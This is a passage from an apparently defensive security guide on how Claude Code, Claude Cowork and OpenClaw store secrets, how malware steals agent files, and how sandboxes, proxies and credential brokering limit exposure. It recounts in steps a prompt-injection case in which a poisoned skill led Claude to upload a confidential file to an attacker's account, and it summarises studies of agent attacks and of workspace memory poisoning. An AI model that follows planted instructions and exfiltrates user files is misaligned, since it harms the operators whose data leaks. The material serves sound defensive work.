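- session indexes and databases, which show what the operator works on and when;
- memory files, the notes that an assistant carries from one session to the next;
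- logs, caches and snapshots of files.

Kramer considers this data easier to read than browser data or most other credentials on a computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to a plaintext transcript and deletes transcripts after 30 days by default.

Some files stay on the machine longer than 30 days. Automatic cleanup keeps memory files. It also keeps transcripts of sessions that the operator started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, unless the operator sets a separate limit for them. If Claude Code cannot determine the storage period, for example because a settings file is unreadable, it pauses the cleanup. A heap snapshot, which is a diagnostic copy of the program's memory, contains the whole conversation and any credentials the program held, and it stays until somebody deletes it by hand.

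Transcripts also weaken protections that work as intended. Suppose the operator keeps a database password in the Mac's Keychain, and the host assistant runs a command that prints it. macOS asks for the operator's consent and gets it. The client then saves the output under `~/.claude/projects`, where any other program under the account can read the password without a prompt. Transcripts can likewise hold less protected copies of a letter from the Documents folder or a token in the containerised agent's log. Restricting access to the original afterwards does not protect the copy.

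### What over a thousand sessions revealed

In 2026 the owner of a hacked server found that the intruder was using it to run Claude Code and Codex. The owner downloaded the intruder's working folder and passed it to the research group OALABS, which published its findings in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The folder held more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The researchers used these and other files to document breaches of at least 14 companies.

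The intruder's sessions also revealed personal information about him. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he had asked Claude to help edit his CV, which included his full name and education, and had confirmed his home IP address in another session. An assistant used for everything accumulates a record of all of it, including details like these that had nothing to do with the break-ins.

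The folder also exposed an innocent software developer, whose copy of Claude Code the intruder had used. The developer ran it on a rented server for website work. OALABS dates the server's compromise to 2 February 2026, and on 16 February an attacker copied the whole server, including the sessions. The researchers could put the developer's work and the attacker's on one timeline. Some of the developer's projects had been active several months before the compromise, so an operator should check what is on the disk rather than assume that a 30-day default has cleared it.

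The same folder held compressed archives of Claude installations stolen from other people. OALABS's find was not unique, since Cisco Talos has since based a study of criminal AI use on a large collection of prompt logs left on computers.

### Theft of agent files in 2026

General-purpose malware was enough for much of this theft. Hudson Rock documented an infection in which a credential stealer took the configuration of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, by searching broadly for sensitive file types and folder names. The thief got an access token for the agent's gateway, the private key that identified the victim's device, and the memory files. Hudson Rock expected malware authors to add modules that target such files.

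In April 2026, malware in a hijacked package of the command-line client for Bitwarden, a password manager, targeted AI tools more deliberately. Palas (2026), in *TeamPCP Campaign Spreads to npm via a Hijacked Bitwarden CLI*, found that the malware searched for configuration files of Claude Code, Amazon's Kiro and their MCP servers, along with SSH keys and cloud credentials. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that it also checked which of six coding assistants were installed and signed in.

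By October two security companies had described malware that steals credentials, including those for AI accounts. Symantec warned about Aoki, which can steal API keys and tokens from several assistants, including Claude and Gemini (Coker 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). Check Point reported on Aokigahara, which targets Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions (Boero 2026, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*). The names are so similar that they may refer to the same program.

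Anthropic's response to hijacked Claude sessions in August 2026 is better evidence of how many people malware has robbed than the malware's capabilities are, because it involved actual victims. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* reports that the company signed affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. The malware was general-purpose, and Anthropic thought a Claude session was probably one of many things it had collected. Two-factor authentication did not help, because a copied session cookie belongs to a user who has already logged in. Okta found AI session tokens and API keys for sale on criminal forums.

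### Defences when the malware runs as the same user

The easiest change is to keep local transcripts for less time. The operator can reduce Claude Code's retention period to one day, or set an environment variable that stops it from writing transcripts and prompt history. With a one-day period, a password that a command printed stays on disk for about a day instead of a month. This helps against malware like the Nx script, which copied what it found in a single pass. It does much less against malware that stays on the machine and can copy each transcript as the client writes it, and it does not affect the provider's copy. The Read rules described earlier keep Claude from creating some of these copies, but they do not restrict other programs.

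According to Anthropic, only file permissions protect transcripts. These permissions keep out other users of the computer, but malware running as the operator passes the same permission check as Claude Code.

Claude Code stores its login token in the Keychain on a Mac and in a plaintext file on Linux, as the blogger cyborghound explains. The Keychain makes the token harder to steal, but it does not protect the transcripts. Malware can also use the login without stealing the token by starting the assistant, which fetches the token itself. The Nx script did this, and 85% of the infected systems in GitGuardian's data were Macs.

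The type of credential also matters. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette told Help Net Security that a standard API key could reach the storage feature used in the company's test, but an OAuth login (the kind a user gets by signing in through a browser) could not. He recommends OAuth where possible and otherwise short-lived, narrowly scoped keys.

A separate user account for the assistant is the strongest of these options, if the operator's everyday account cannot read its files or switch to it without a password. Malware that the operator downloads then cannot access the assistant's login or transcripts. But coding assistants also install packages, and malware in those packages runs in the assistant's account, where it can access both. It can also access the shared project folder, but not the operator's browser profile, SSH keys or private messages.

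It therefore makes sense to install packages somewhere that holds neither the assistant nor the operator's files, such as a container with only the project folder mounted. The Nx script uploaded its results only where it found GitHub's command-line program and could create a repository, so it would have had no way to send them from a container without a GitHub login. The Bitwarden package, however, sent the data it stole to the attacker's own server and used GitHub as a fallback, so an egress allowlist is also worth having.

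Turning off npm's install scripts, which Palas recommends for untrusted packages, would have stopped the Nx malware from running at installation. It would not have been enough against the Bitwarden package, which also ran its code whenever the user started the program.

After an infection, the operator often cannot tell whether the malware read the transcripts. Kramer notes that standard file monitoring on macOS records changes but does not confirm reads, and that Windows needs extra auditing to record reads. The safe assumption is that every credential in the stored sessions has leaked. Many Nx victims were slow to act on far clearer evidence. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing them, and most stayed valid until GitHub revoked them. The operator has to remove the malware before replacing the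 credentials, because a program still running under the account can collect the new ones too.

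## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine and an approved network destination

Operators who want to run downloaded code away from their own files usually have to set up the boundary themselves. Anthropic built one into Cowork, its agent for office work. When Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the agent and its commands both ran in a virtual machine (VM) on the operator's computer. Anthropic has since changed the design twice, altering the data paths each time.

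### The first design

The VM ran Linux on the host operating system's built-in hypervisor. According to Anthropic, Cowork mounted the operator's chosen workspace folder and a `.claude` folder, and nothing else on the host was visible from inside the VM. The operator's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The VM held only a token for the current session, which had reduced permissions and could be revoked separately from the operator's login.

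In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop (the cycle of model requests and tool calls) also ran inside the VM, as an ordinary Linux user. With Claude Code's built-in sandbox, an injected prompt or a careless approval can get the client to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork avoided this weakness because no component outside the VM had the authority to make such an exception.

If one of the infected Nx packages had run in such a VM, it would have found the mounted folders and the session token, but not the operator's SSH keys or browser profile.

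### Moving the agent loop to the host

In the first design, Cowork stopped working altogether when the VM failed to start, so the agent was not available to help the operator fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM.

Local MCP servers also moved to the host. They had been harder to audit inside the VM, VM updates could break them, and some needed to work with host programs such as databases. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists organisations that joined during the research preview as still awaiting migration.

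Anthropic says moving the agent loop had minimal security impact because the VM still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs. This is fair for shell commands and scripts, which fail with an error instead of running on the host if the VM is unavailable. But the agent does more than run code, and the new design opened or widened three data paths on the host.

The first is through Claude's file tools. Previously, files outside the mounted folders were absent from the VM. Now the Claude Desktop application, which runs with the operator's permissions, checks whether a requested path is in a connected folder. A mistake in that check could expose the rest of the disk. For example, Anthropic warns other developers not to check a path before resolving symbolic links, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

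Web fetches also start from the host, so the VM's network limits don't apply to them. According to Anthropic's documentation for the edition of Claude Desktop that it offers to government agencies, the application itself checks each fetch and each redirect against the egress allowlist.

Local MCP servers are the largest of the three. As with Claude Code, they run with the operator's full access. In the government edition, the allowlist covers shell commands and web fetches but not connectors, the links between Claude and outside services. Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software a user chooses to install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. That is reasonable if someone makes the decision, which on the example laptop falls to the operator, who is also the administrator.

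"Minimal" is therefore about right for an operator with no local MCP servers, but too favorable for someone who has installed several. It is also accurate only if the VM's file limits hold. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI showed a way past them on Macs. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the VM had a writable mount of the host's files that only the VM's root user was meant to access, and that a Linux kernel bug let an ordinary session gain root access. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report as "informative" without a direct fix, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

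By October 2026 the cloud was the standard arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the device before 6 October still run locally. The three designs compare as follows:

| | First design | Later local design | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the VM | On the host | On Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and generated code | In the VM | In the VM | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
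| Local MCP servers | In the VM | On the host | On the host, through Claude Desktop |
| Main limit on local files | The VM's mounts | Application checks for file tools, mounts for code | Application checks in Claude Desktop |

In a cloud session, code that breaks out of its sandbox is on Anthropic's servers rather than the operator's laptop, but the operator discloses more to Anthropic. The files a script processes have to be sent to those servers, whereas only the script's output went to Anthropic when it ran locally. Anthropic also saves sessions and files to the user's account.

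According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session can still use the laptop's local folders, local MCP servers and browser, and can control the computer itself, while Claude Desktop is open and connected. Closing the application cuts off all of this access.

### What a mounted folder can expose

Local Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only mode protects the originals from any change. The no-delete mode suits an agent that has to edit or sort files, although the agent can presumably still overwrite their contents with something useless.

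All three modes let the agent read everything in the folder, so choosing a stricter one does not keep secrets from the agent or the model provider. Disclosure depends on the choice of folder. A software project may contain an `.env` file, a copy of a customer database, or a password deleted from the code but still in the version history. An office folder may contain payroll records or scanned passports.

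People who use Cowork to tidy their files are likely to connect the folders with the most varied contents. The security company PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic advised against giving Cowork access to sensitive files while encouraging people to use it to organise their Desktop. Few people know everything on their Desktop, so they may not know whether it contains sensitive files.

The first design also mounted a `.claude` folder, but Anthropic does not specify which one. If it was in the operator's home folder, the VM could have held transcripts of earlier Claude Code sessions, including any passwords that commands had printed.

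An operator can reduce this exposure by creating a folder for each task and copying in only the files the task needs, or by attaching files individually. In the government edition, Cowork gives the sandbox read-only access to attached files, whereas connecting a folder mounts the whole folder. Companies can restrict which folders their employees may mount.

### Files sent to an approved address

Cowork's VM could contact only a short list of domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which the agent needs to reach the model. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how files could leave through that address. Willison (2026) linked to the report on 14 January, under the same title.

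PromptArmor's researchers played both the operator and the attacker. The file travelled as follows:

1. The operator connected a folder of confidential property files to Cowork.
2. The operator also gave Cowork a document of the kind people find online. It looked like a skill for analysing property files, but it contained hidden instructions.
3. The operator asked for an analysis. Claude read the document and followed the hidden instructions.
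4. Claude ran a command in the VM that sent one of the property files to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores files for use with a model. The request carried the attacker's API key.
5. The egress proxy checked the destination, found it on the allowlist and let the request through.
6. Anthropic's servers stored the file in the account that the key belonged to. The attacker could then open a conversation with Claude and ask about its contents, which included partial social security numbers.

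The operator did not have to approve any step. All three parts of the lethal trifecta were present: a private folder, a stranger's document and an outbound connection. The VM worked as intended, since no code escaped to the host and no file outside the workspace was involved.

A list of actors should have separate entries for Anthropic's two roles here. As the model provider, Anthropic would have received the file's contents whenever Claude read them for the analysis. It also ran a storage service on which anyone, including the attacker, could have an account. By using the product, the operator had accepted disclosure to the model provider, but not disclosure through the storage service.

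The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test involving a malicious integration guide, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to send out customer records. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, prompt-injection attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%. An attacker who puts a document online for thousands of people to download gets many attempts, so the path is still worth closing even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

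The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, after finding the same path in the code-running feature of Claude's chat product. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the report was closed within an hour as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and that closing this one had been a mistake. The path was still open when Cowork came out in January.

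The initial classification was wrong for a reason that applies to other cases too. The model misbehaved when it followed a stranger's instructions, but a narrower network rule could still have protected the operator. The existing rule allowed more than the product needed.

### Tying requests to the session's own token

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was deploying updates to the VM in response. Anthropic's late-May article on containment describes the repair. It does not name the outside party that reported the problem, but the attack path it describes matches PromptArmor's.

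Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the VM, which intercepts requests to `api.anthropic.com` and passes on only those that carry the session token issued to that VM. If a command uses an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request, even though the destination is allowed and the key is valid. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

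Rehberger had suggested the same principle in 2025, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic could not make this check on its own servers, where an upload from Cowork looks like an upload from any other customer's program. The attacker's key belonged to a real account, and storing files in that account was a normal use of the service. The proxy runs inside the VM, so every request it intercepts comes from a Cowork session, which needs no key but its own.

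This argument rules out the server but not the host, which could also identify traffic from the VM. Code that gained root access inside the VM might be able to tamper with a proxy running there, so a proxy on the host would have an advantage. Pluto Security describes additional filtering on the host in Cowork's local design. For cloud sessions, Anthropic puts the mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, where code inside cannot reconfigure it.

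The network rule has to cover whose account receives a request as well as which function it calls. Blocking the Files API would have been simpler, and the rules on method and path that Wang and Zheng recommend could do it, but the model API would still be open because Cowork cannot work without it. Rehberger had first considered sending data to the attacker's account through the model API, and chose the Files API because it could carry whole files.

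### An allowed domain allows everything behind it

Anthropic now recommends treating each domain on the allowlist as permission to use every function that a program can reach through it. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could answer had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Pluto Security lists GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm among the domains that Cowork's VM could reach on company plans. Anyone with an account can upload to the registries too, so they have the same gap as GitHub. Rehberger warned that other domains on the chat product's list might permit similar disclosures. The new proxy checks only traffic to Anthropic's API, so it does not address that risk.

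For each domain on an allowlist, an operator should therefore find out:

- whether the service accepts uploads, posts or messages;
- whether strangers can have accounts there;
- whether the service will fetch other addresses on request, in which case it may pass data on to places that are not on the list;
- whether the proxy can restrict requests to the operator's own account.

A domain that only serves files is safer, which is why a package mirror that the operator controls is safer than a public registry. A request to such a domain can still carry a little data in its URL.

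SideKernel's switch, described earlier, blocks all traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`, the same allowlist entry that failed in Cowork. Whether the switch is restrictive enough depends on whether the proxy rejects keys other than the operator's.

In the government edition, the allowlist does not govern web searches or connectors. Each web search sends the text of the query to another company, though by default this edition shows users the query before sending it.

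Anthropic concluded that standard components such as the hypervisor held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. The July report on Macs complicates this a little, because the bug was in the Linux kernel, which is also a standard component. But it took the extra mount to turn a problem inside the VM into access to the host.

### What endpoint monitoring can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. EDR software on the host cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's VM and detects the VM only as a single hypervisor process. If a command in the VM reads two hundred files and uploads one, the software cannot attribute those steps to individual programs, as it could if the command ran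 on the host.

Cloud sessions are even less visible because they run on Anthropic's machines. The later local design restored a little visibility by running local MCP servers as ordinary programs on the host.

As a partial remedy, Cowork can export a record of its activity in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the exported events cover tool calls, connected folders, approval decisions and errors. Like Claude Code's tracing feature, the export links each event to a prompt and stays off until an administrator enters a destination. Only Team and Enterprise plans include it.

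By default, current versions of Claude Desktop leave the text of prompts, Claude's answers and tool inputs out of the export. An investigator can see that Claude ran a command but not what the command was. Including the content fills this gap but also copies any secrets in the commands into the company's logging system. Even without the content, the export includes email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages, which can repeat part of a failed request. Some older versions include the content unless an administrator turns it off.

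The company wants to monitor Cowork, but the export contains Cowork's own records of its tool calls. EDR software, by contrast, observes a program from outside. If one command starts a script that opens many files, the record of that command may not list them.

A complete record may not reveal a theft either. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. In the January case, that would have been a command contacting Anthropic's own domain. The export is much more useful for investigating a suspected theft than for detecting one.

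Isolation was still the better choice for most of Cowork's users, because a file that was never in the VM cannot be stolen from it, while EDR software might detect a theft only once it has begun. The design does conflict with the needs of companies that must be able to inspect every process, and Anthropic advises them to resolve this before they deploy Cowork.

### Keeping the real key outside

Cowork's session token is an example of credential brokering, in which a component outside the sandbox holds the real key and the agent either gets a weaker substitute or has the component act for it. Anyone who steals the substitute gets only the access it carries, and only while it remains valid. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the tokens in the sandbox expire within hours, and the logins for connected services never enter the sandbox.

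Claude Code's cloud sessions use a more elaborate version for GitHub. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes the current rules. When Claude pushes code, meaning that it uploads changes to the project's shared copy:

1. The Git program in the session's VM sends the request to a proxy, along with a credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks that the push goes to the session's current working branch, a separate line of changes.
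3. The proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The proxy also allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. A real GitHub token often covers every repository its owner can edit, so the proxy narrows the session's access as well as hiding the key.

Anthropic keeps the real token encrypted on its own servers, which protects it from code in the VM but means that Anthropic also holds it. In Cowork's first design, the credentials stayed on the operator's machine. Either arrangement is satisfactory for an operator worried mainly about a hijacked agent, but one who also worries about a break-in at Anthropic has reason to prefer the local design.

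Brokering covers only services that someone has built a broker for. Claude Code's cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets, so a user whose program needs a database password may be tempted to put it in an environment variable, where any command Claude runs can read it. If the environment is shared across a company, every member's sessions receive the password. Anthropic advises against putting credentials in these variables.

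The more basic limit is that the agent can still misuse the access it has. A hijacked Claude Code session never receives the GitHub token, but it can read the private code in the attached repositories and push a harmful change to its branch. If a user has connected a mailbox, the agent can read the mail without having the password. Limiting this misuse takes further restrictions. For example, the Microsoft 365 connector in the government edition always prompts the user before it sends a message, but users can allow reading without a prompt.

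Brokering would not have stopped the January disclosure. The operator's credentials stayed safe in the keychain, but the attacker did not need them because the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's own key.

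## OpenClaw: a host gateway with tools in containers

Anthropic chooses the boundary for Cowork's users, but OpenClaw, which is self-hosted, has no active boundary until the operator sets one up. The operator can run OpenClaw entirely on the host, run only its tools in containers, or run the whole program in a container.

### The gateway and its files

OpenClaw's central process is the gateway, which runs continuously and waits for messages. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it holds the logins for chat channels such as WhatsApp and Slack, the configuration, and the credentials. It also sends requests to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a shell command or a file edit, the gateway starts the tool on the host or in a sandbox, depending on the configuration. By default, sandboxing is off and shell commands run on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt.

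OpenClaw stores nearly everything under `~/.openclaw`, and the project tells operators to assume that any file there may contain secrets or private data. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* and OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* give the locations:

- The model login and the session transcripts share one database per agent, so a thief who copies that file gets both. A model key may also be in an environment variable or a `.env` file.
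- A WhatsApp login has its own file, while Slack, Discord and Telegram tokens are usually in the configuration or the environment.
- A shared database holds access tokens for MCP servers.
- A folder named `sandboxes` accumulates copies of files that sandboxed tools have read or written.
- The workspace, by default `~/.openclaw/workspace`, holds the agent's instructions, memory files and skills.

OpenClaw redacts its logs and transcripts, and no setting turns this off. The project still warns that transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output. Operators can add redaction patterns, but pattern matching catches an API key, which has a recognisable format, much more easily than a password in the middle of a sentence.

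The chat platforms are actors that are absent when Claude Code runs in a terminal. If the operator runs a model locally, prompts stay on the machine, but Slack or Telegram still stores the messages on its own servers.

### Three places to put the boundary

| | Everything on the host | Gateway on the host, tools in containers | Whole gateway in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key, messaging tokens and transcripts | On the host | On the host | In the container, normally through a mount of the host's `~/.openclaw` |
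| Workspace | On the host | On the host; tools get a separate folder or a mount | Mounted from the host |
| What the agent's commands can read | Whatever the operator's account can read | The container's files and mounts | The container's files and mounts, including OpenClaw's own keys |
| What other programs under the operator's account can read | All of it | All of it | Whatever is in the mounted host folders |

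When everything runs on the host, the workspace is only a starting folder, so a command that gives a full path can open files elsewhere on the disk. The exposure is much like that of Claude Code without a sandbox, except that OpenClaw may also take requests from people in a chat.

When tools run in containers, the keys stay with the gateway, where a hijacked command cannot read them. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes two modes. In `all` mode, every session uses a sandbox. In `non-main` mode, group chats and channels use a sandbox, but the operator's main chat runs its tools on the host. The `non-main` mode therefore protects against other people's messages, but not against a hostile web page that the operator asks about in the main chat. By default, an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, but the operator can choose one per session.

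The default container has no network, its system files are read-only, and its processes run without root's special powers. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* adds a setting that stops a process from gaining new privileges. Elevated mode is a deliberate exception that runs permitted commands outside the sandbox.

Putting the whole gateway in a container keeps the agent from reaching the operator's SSH keys or browser profile unless somebody mounts them. But tool sandboxing remains off unless the operator enables it, so by default commands run in the same container as the model key and messaging tokens, and that container needs internet access to work. This arrangement works well for an operator who worries mainly about the laptop, but it poorly protects somebody whose WhatsApp account matters more than their source code.

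### What a mount exposes

A container can read any host folder that the operator mounts in it. OpenClaw checks the mounts for its tool containers against a list of blocked locations and refuses any that match. The list includes the Docker socket (explained below), system folders such as `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys` and `/dev`, and common places for credentials such as `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, `~/.config`, `~/.docker`, `~/.gnupg` and `~/.npm`. OpenClaw checks again after resolving symbolic links, so it also refuses a link to a blocked folder. Operators cannot turn off this list.

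The list helps guard against carelessness, but it cannot identify every folder that contains a secret. For example, a project folder with an `.env` file is treated as an ordinary mount. On a Mac, Chrome keeps its profile under `~/Library`, which is not among OpenClaw's examples. The checks also apply to tool containers. When the operator runs the gateway itself in Docker, OpenClaw's setup takes extra mounts from an environment variable and Docker creates them, presumably without the same checks.

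The project recommends mounting sensitive files read-only. As with Cowork's folder modes, this prevents changes but not disclosure. Suppose the operator mounts a folder of contracts read-only in a container with no network:

1. The model requests a command that prints one of the contracts.
2. The command runs in the container, and its output returns to the gateway.
3. The gateway adds the output to the transcript and to the next request to the model provider.

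The provider now has the contract, although the container never had a network connection. The gateway can also send the text in a chat message. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the message tool can by default send messages to other conversations, including those on other chat services. An operator who relies on the container's lack of network access to prevent data theft should also restrict messaging.

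### Environment variables and local services

Commands in a tool container do not inherit the gateway's environment variables. If a skill needs an API key, the operator has to pass it to the container. Any other command in that container can then read the key, including one from a different skill.

OpenClaw can also store references to secrets in its configuration instead of the secrets themselves. The project cautions that this provides no isolation. An agent with file or shell tools can still read a plaintext key left in an old configuration file, according to its guidance on secrets.

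A common reason to turn on the network is that installing packages fails without it. OpenClaw blocks two network settings, according to its *Sandboxing* documentation. One shares the host's network with the container, which would let the container reach even services meant only for local programs. The other joins another container's network, and the operator can override that block. An ordinary Docker network is still available, and from there a container can usually reach host services that accept outside connections, such as a development database with no password.

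Sometimes the agent needs a service on the host. In Docker's guide to running OpenClaw in Docker Sandboxes, that service is a language model. The operator gives the agent access to it by allowing the sandbox's proxy to contact `localhost`, the host's address for its own services. The command in the guide doesn't specify a port, so it may also give the agent access to other local services.

On a normal host installation, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. The container images listen more widely by default, and the project tells operators to require authentication when using them. Moving the gateway into a container can therefore open a network path that the host installation did not have.

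### Access to the Docker daemon

Docker creates containers through a background service called the daemon, which normally runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. Other programs send the daemon requests through a socket, a special file on the host. A program with access to the socket can have the daemon start a container with any host folder mounted, and so reach files that the program's own account or container could not open. Access to the daemon therefore usually gives a program control of the host.

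Rootless Docker and Docker Desktop on a Mac are partial exceptions. Rootless Docker has only the permissions of the account that runs it. Docker Desktop's daemon runs in a virtual machine and can mount only the folders shared with that machine, but by default these include the operator's home folder. On a laptop with one user, most of the valuable files are in that folder.

The project warns operators never to mount the socket in an agent's sandbox container. But the gateway needs access to the daemon to create those containers. If the gateway runs on the host, that access may give it more power than the operator's account would otherwise have. If it runs in a container, it uses the host's daemon through a mounted socket, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can use that socket to reach the host.

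If the gateway's container has no access to the socket, the agent's commands run beside the gateway's keys. Giving it access separates the commands, but the outer container then does little to protect the host from the gateway. An operator who wants both layers can avoid this tradeoff by having OpenClaw run tools on another machine over SSH, which needs no local daemon, or by putting the gateway and its own Docker daemon together in a VM.

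### Files that host software later trusts

Code in a container can affect the host without escaping the container. If it can write to a mounted host folder, it can leave a file there that a host program later runs or acts on. Editors load settings from project folders, Git runs hooks, build tools run scripts, and AI assistants follow instruction files. These programs run with the operator's permissions. Pillar Security reported this kind of failure in AI agents in July 2026.

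OpenClaw's workspace can also carry an attack from the sandbox back to the host. The gateway loads workspace files such as `SOUL.md`, which sets the agent's manner, into the model's context. If the operator uses `non-main` mode and makes the workspace writable in the sandbox, a hostile message in a group chat could get the agent to add an instruction to one of those files. When the operator next uses the main chat, the model reads that instruction in a session whose tools run on the host.

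The defence is to block writes to any file that host software executes or takes instructions from. Claude Code's sandbox blocks some of these writes by default. With OpenClaw, the simplest way is to leave workspace access at its default, `none`, which gives the tools a separate folder, or to set it to read-only. If the agent has to deliver files, it can write them to an output folder that the operator checks before opening anything there in an editor.

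This rule cannot cover source code that the agent is supposed to edit, so the operator has to review those changes or run the resulting program inside the container too.

### What 446 security advisories reveal

The gateway enforces all these settings. It creates the containers, checks the mounts and accepts or rejects messages based on their sender, so a bug in its code can make a careful configuration ineffective.

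Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such bugs in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The largest group, 77 advisories, concerned authorisation bypass, in which a program does something for a person who lacks permission. Another 31 concerned file paths that led outside the intended folder, and 15 concerned symbolic links.

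Many of these bugs require no mistake by the model. In one, an error message could include a Telegram URL. Telegram puts a bot's token in the URLs used to control the bot, so anyone who reads the message may get the token.

The number of advisories is hard to interpret, because a popular project attracts many people looking for bugs, and the advisories describe bugs that people found and fixed. The number is still a strong reason to install updates promptly.

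Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automated scanners could find the bugs. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and then tried the rules on the 217 later ones. The standard rules flagged 21.7% of the later advisories with Semgrep and 13.8% with CodeQL. Adding the new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%.

Those rates are probably too high, because a scanner got credit for any alarm in a file that the fix had changed, even if the alarm was about something unrelated. On the current OpenClaw code, Semgrep with the new rules raised 3,473 alarms across 16,433 files. At most about one file in five had an alarm, but a fix that changes several files has a fair chance of including a file with an alarm. When the researchers checked 50 alarms by hand, 25 from each scanner, only 6 were correct. The broadest rules produced no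 correct alarms in that sample.

The scanners are therefore more useful to OpenClaw's developers than to an operator, who has no practical way to confirm that a given version is safe. More useful to the operator is Zhang and colleagues' finding that every stage of the agent's program runs with the same privileges. This means nothing inside the program stops a fault from spreading, so any containment has to come from outside, through a separate user account, a VM or another computer.

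### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested agents as they ran, rather than analyzing their source code. They compared agents to operating systems, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel that should control it. They chose the most popular project on GitHub in each of four categories: OpenClaw, IronClaw (built for security), Nanobot (built to be small) and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox.

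Each agent ran in its own VM, which the researchers reset before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account. The attacks came from a chat contact or a malicious skill, and each counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
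| On the agent's files, credentials and settings (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Across users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Through messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All 16 scenarios | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

OpenClaw was tested in its default arrangement, with everything on the host, so its result does not show how its tool containers would have performed. The comparison is also slightly unfair to OpenClaw. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is also off by default, because Nanobot's documentation recommends it. IronClaw's total benefits from four scenarios that did not apply to it because it lacks the relevant features.

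OpenClaw and NemoClaw are the most useful pair to compare because they are nearly the same agent, except that NemoClaw has an outer sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), NemoClaw makes key system folders read-only, limits writes to a few locations, and does not let the agent change these rules while it runs. In the tests, it stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw: overwriting the agent's code, reading environment variables, collecting credentials, changing the configuration, and fetching arbitrary web pages.

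The other eleven attacks still worked. In one, a chat contact could read another contact's data. In another, the agent would message people it had no reason to contact. Both succeeded on all four agents. A sandbox around the whole agent cannot prevent them because the sandbox contains both contacts' data and the means of sending messages.

The main tests used one open-weight model. The researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most still worked, some after changes to the prompt. Only the attempt to read another user's data with GPT-5.5 failed within the available budget. Better models may help somewhat, but an operator has no reason to expect them to keep users separate if the software does not.

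### One trusted operator per gateway

OpenClaw does not claim to isolate users from one another. An earlier version of its security guidance assumed one trusted operator per gateway, but its *Security trust model* now also allows a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its power to use tools. People who may be hostile to one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines. The project does not treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also bypasses another control.

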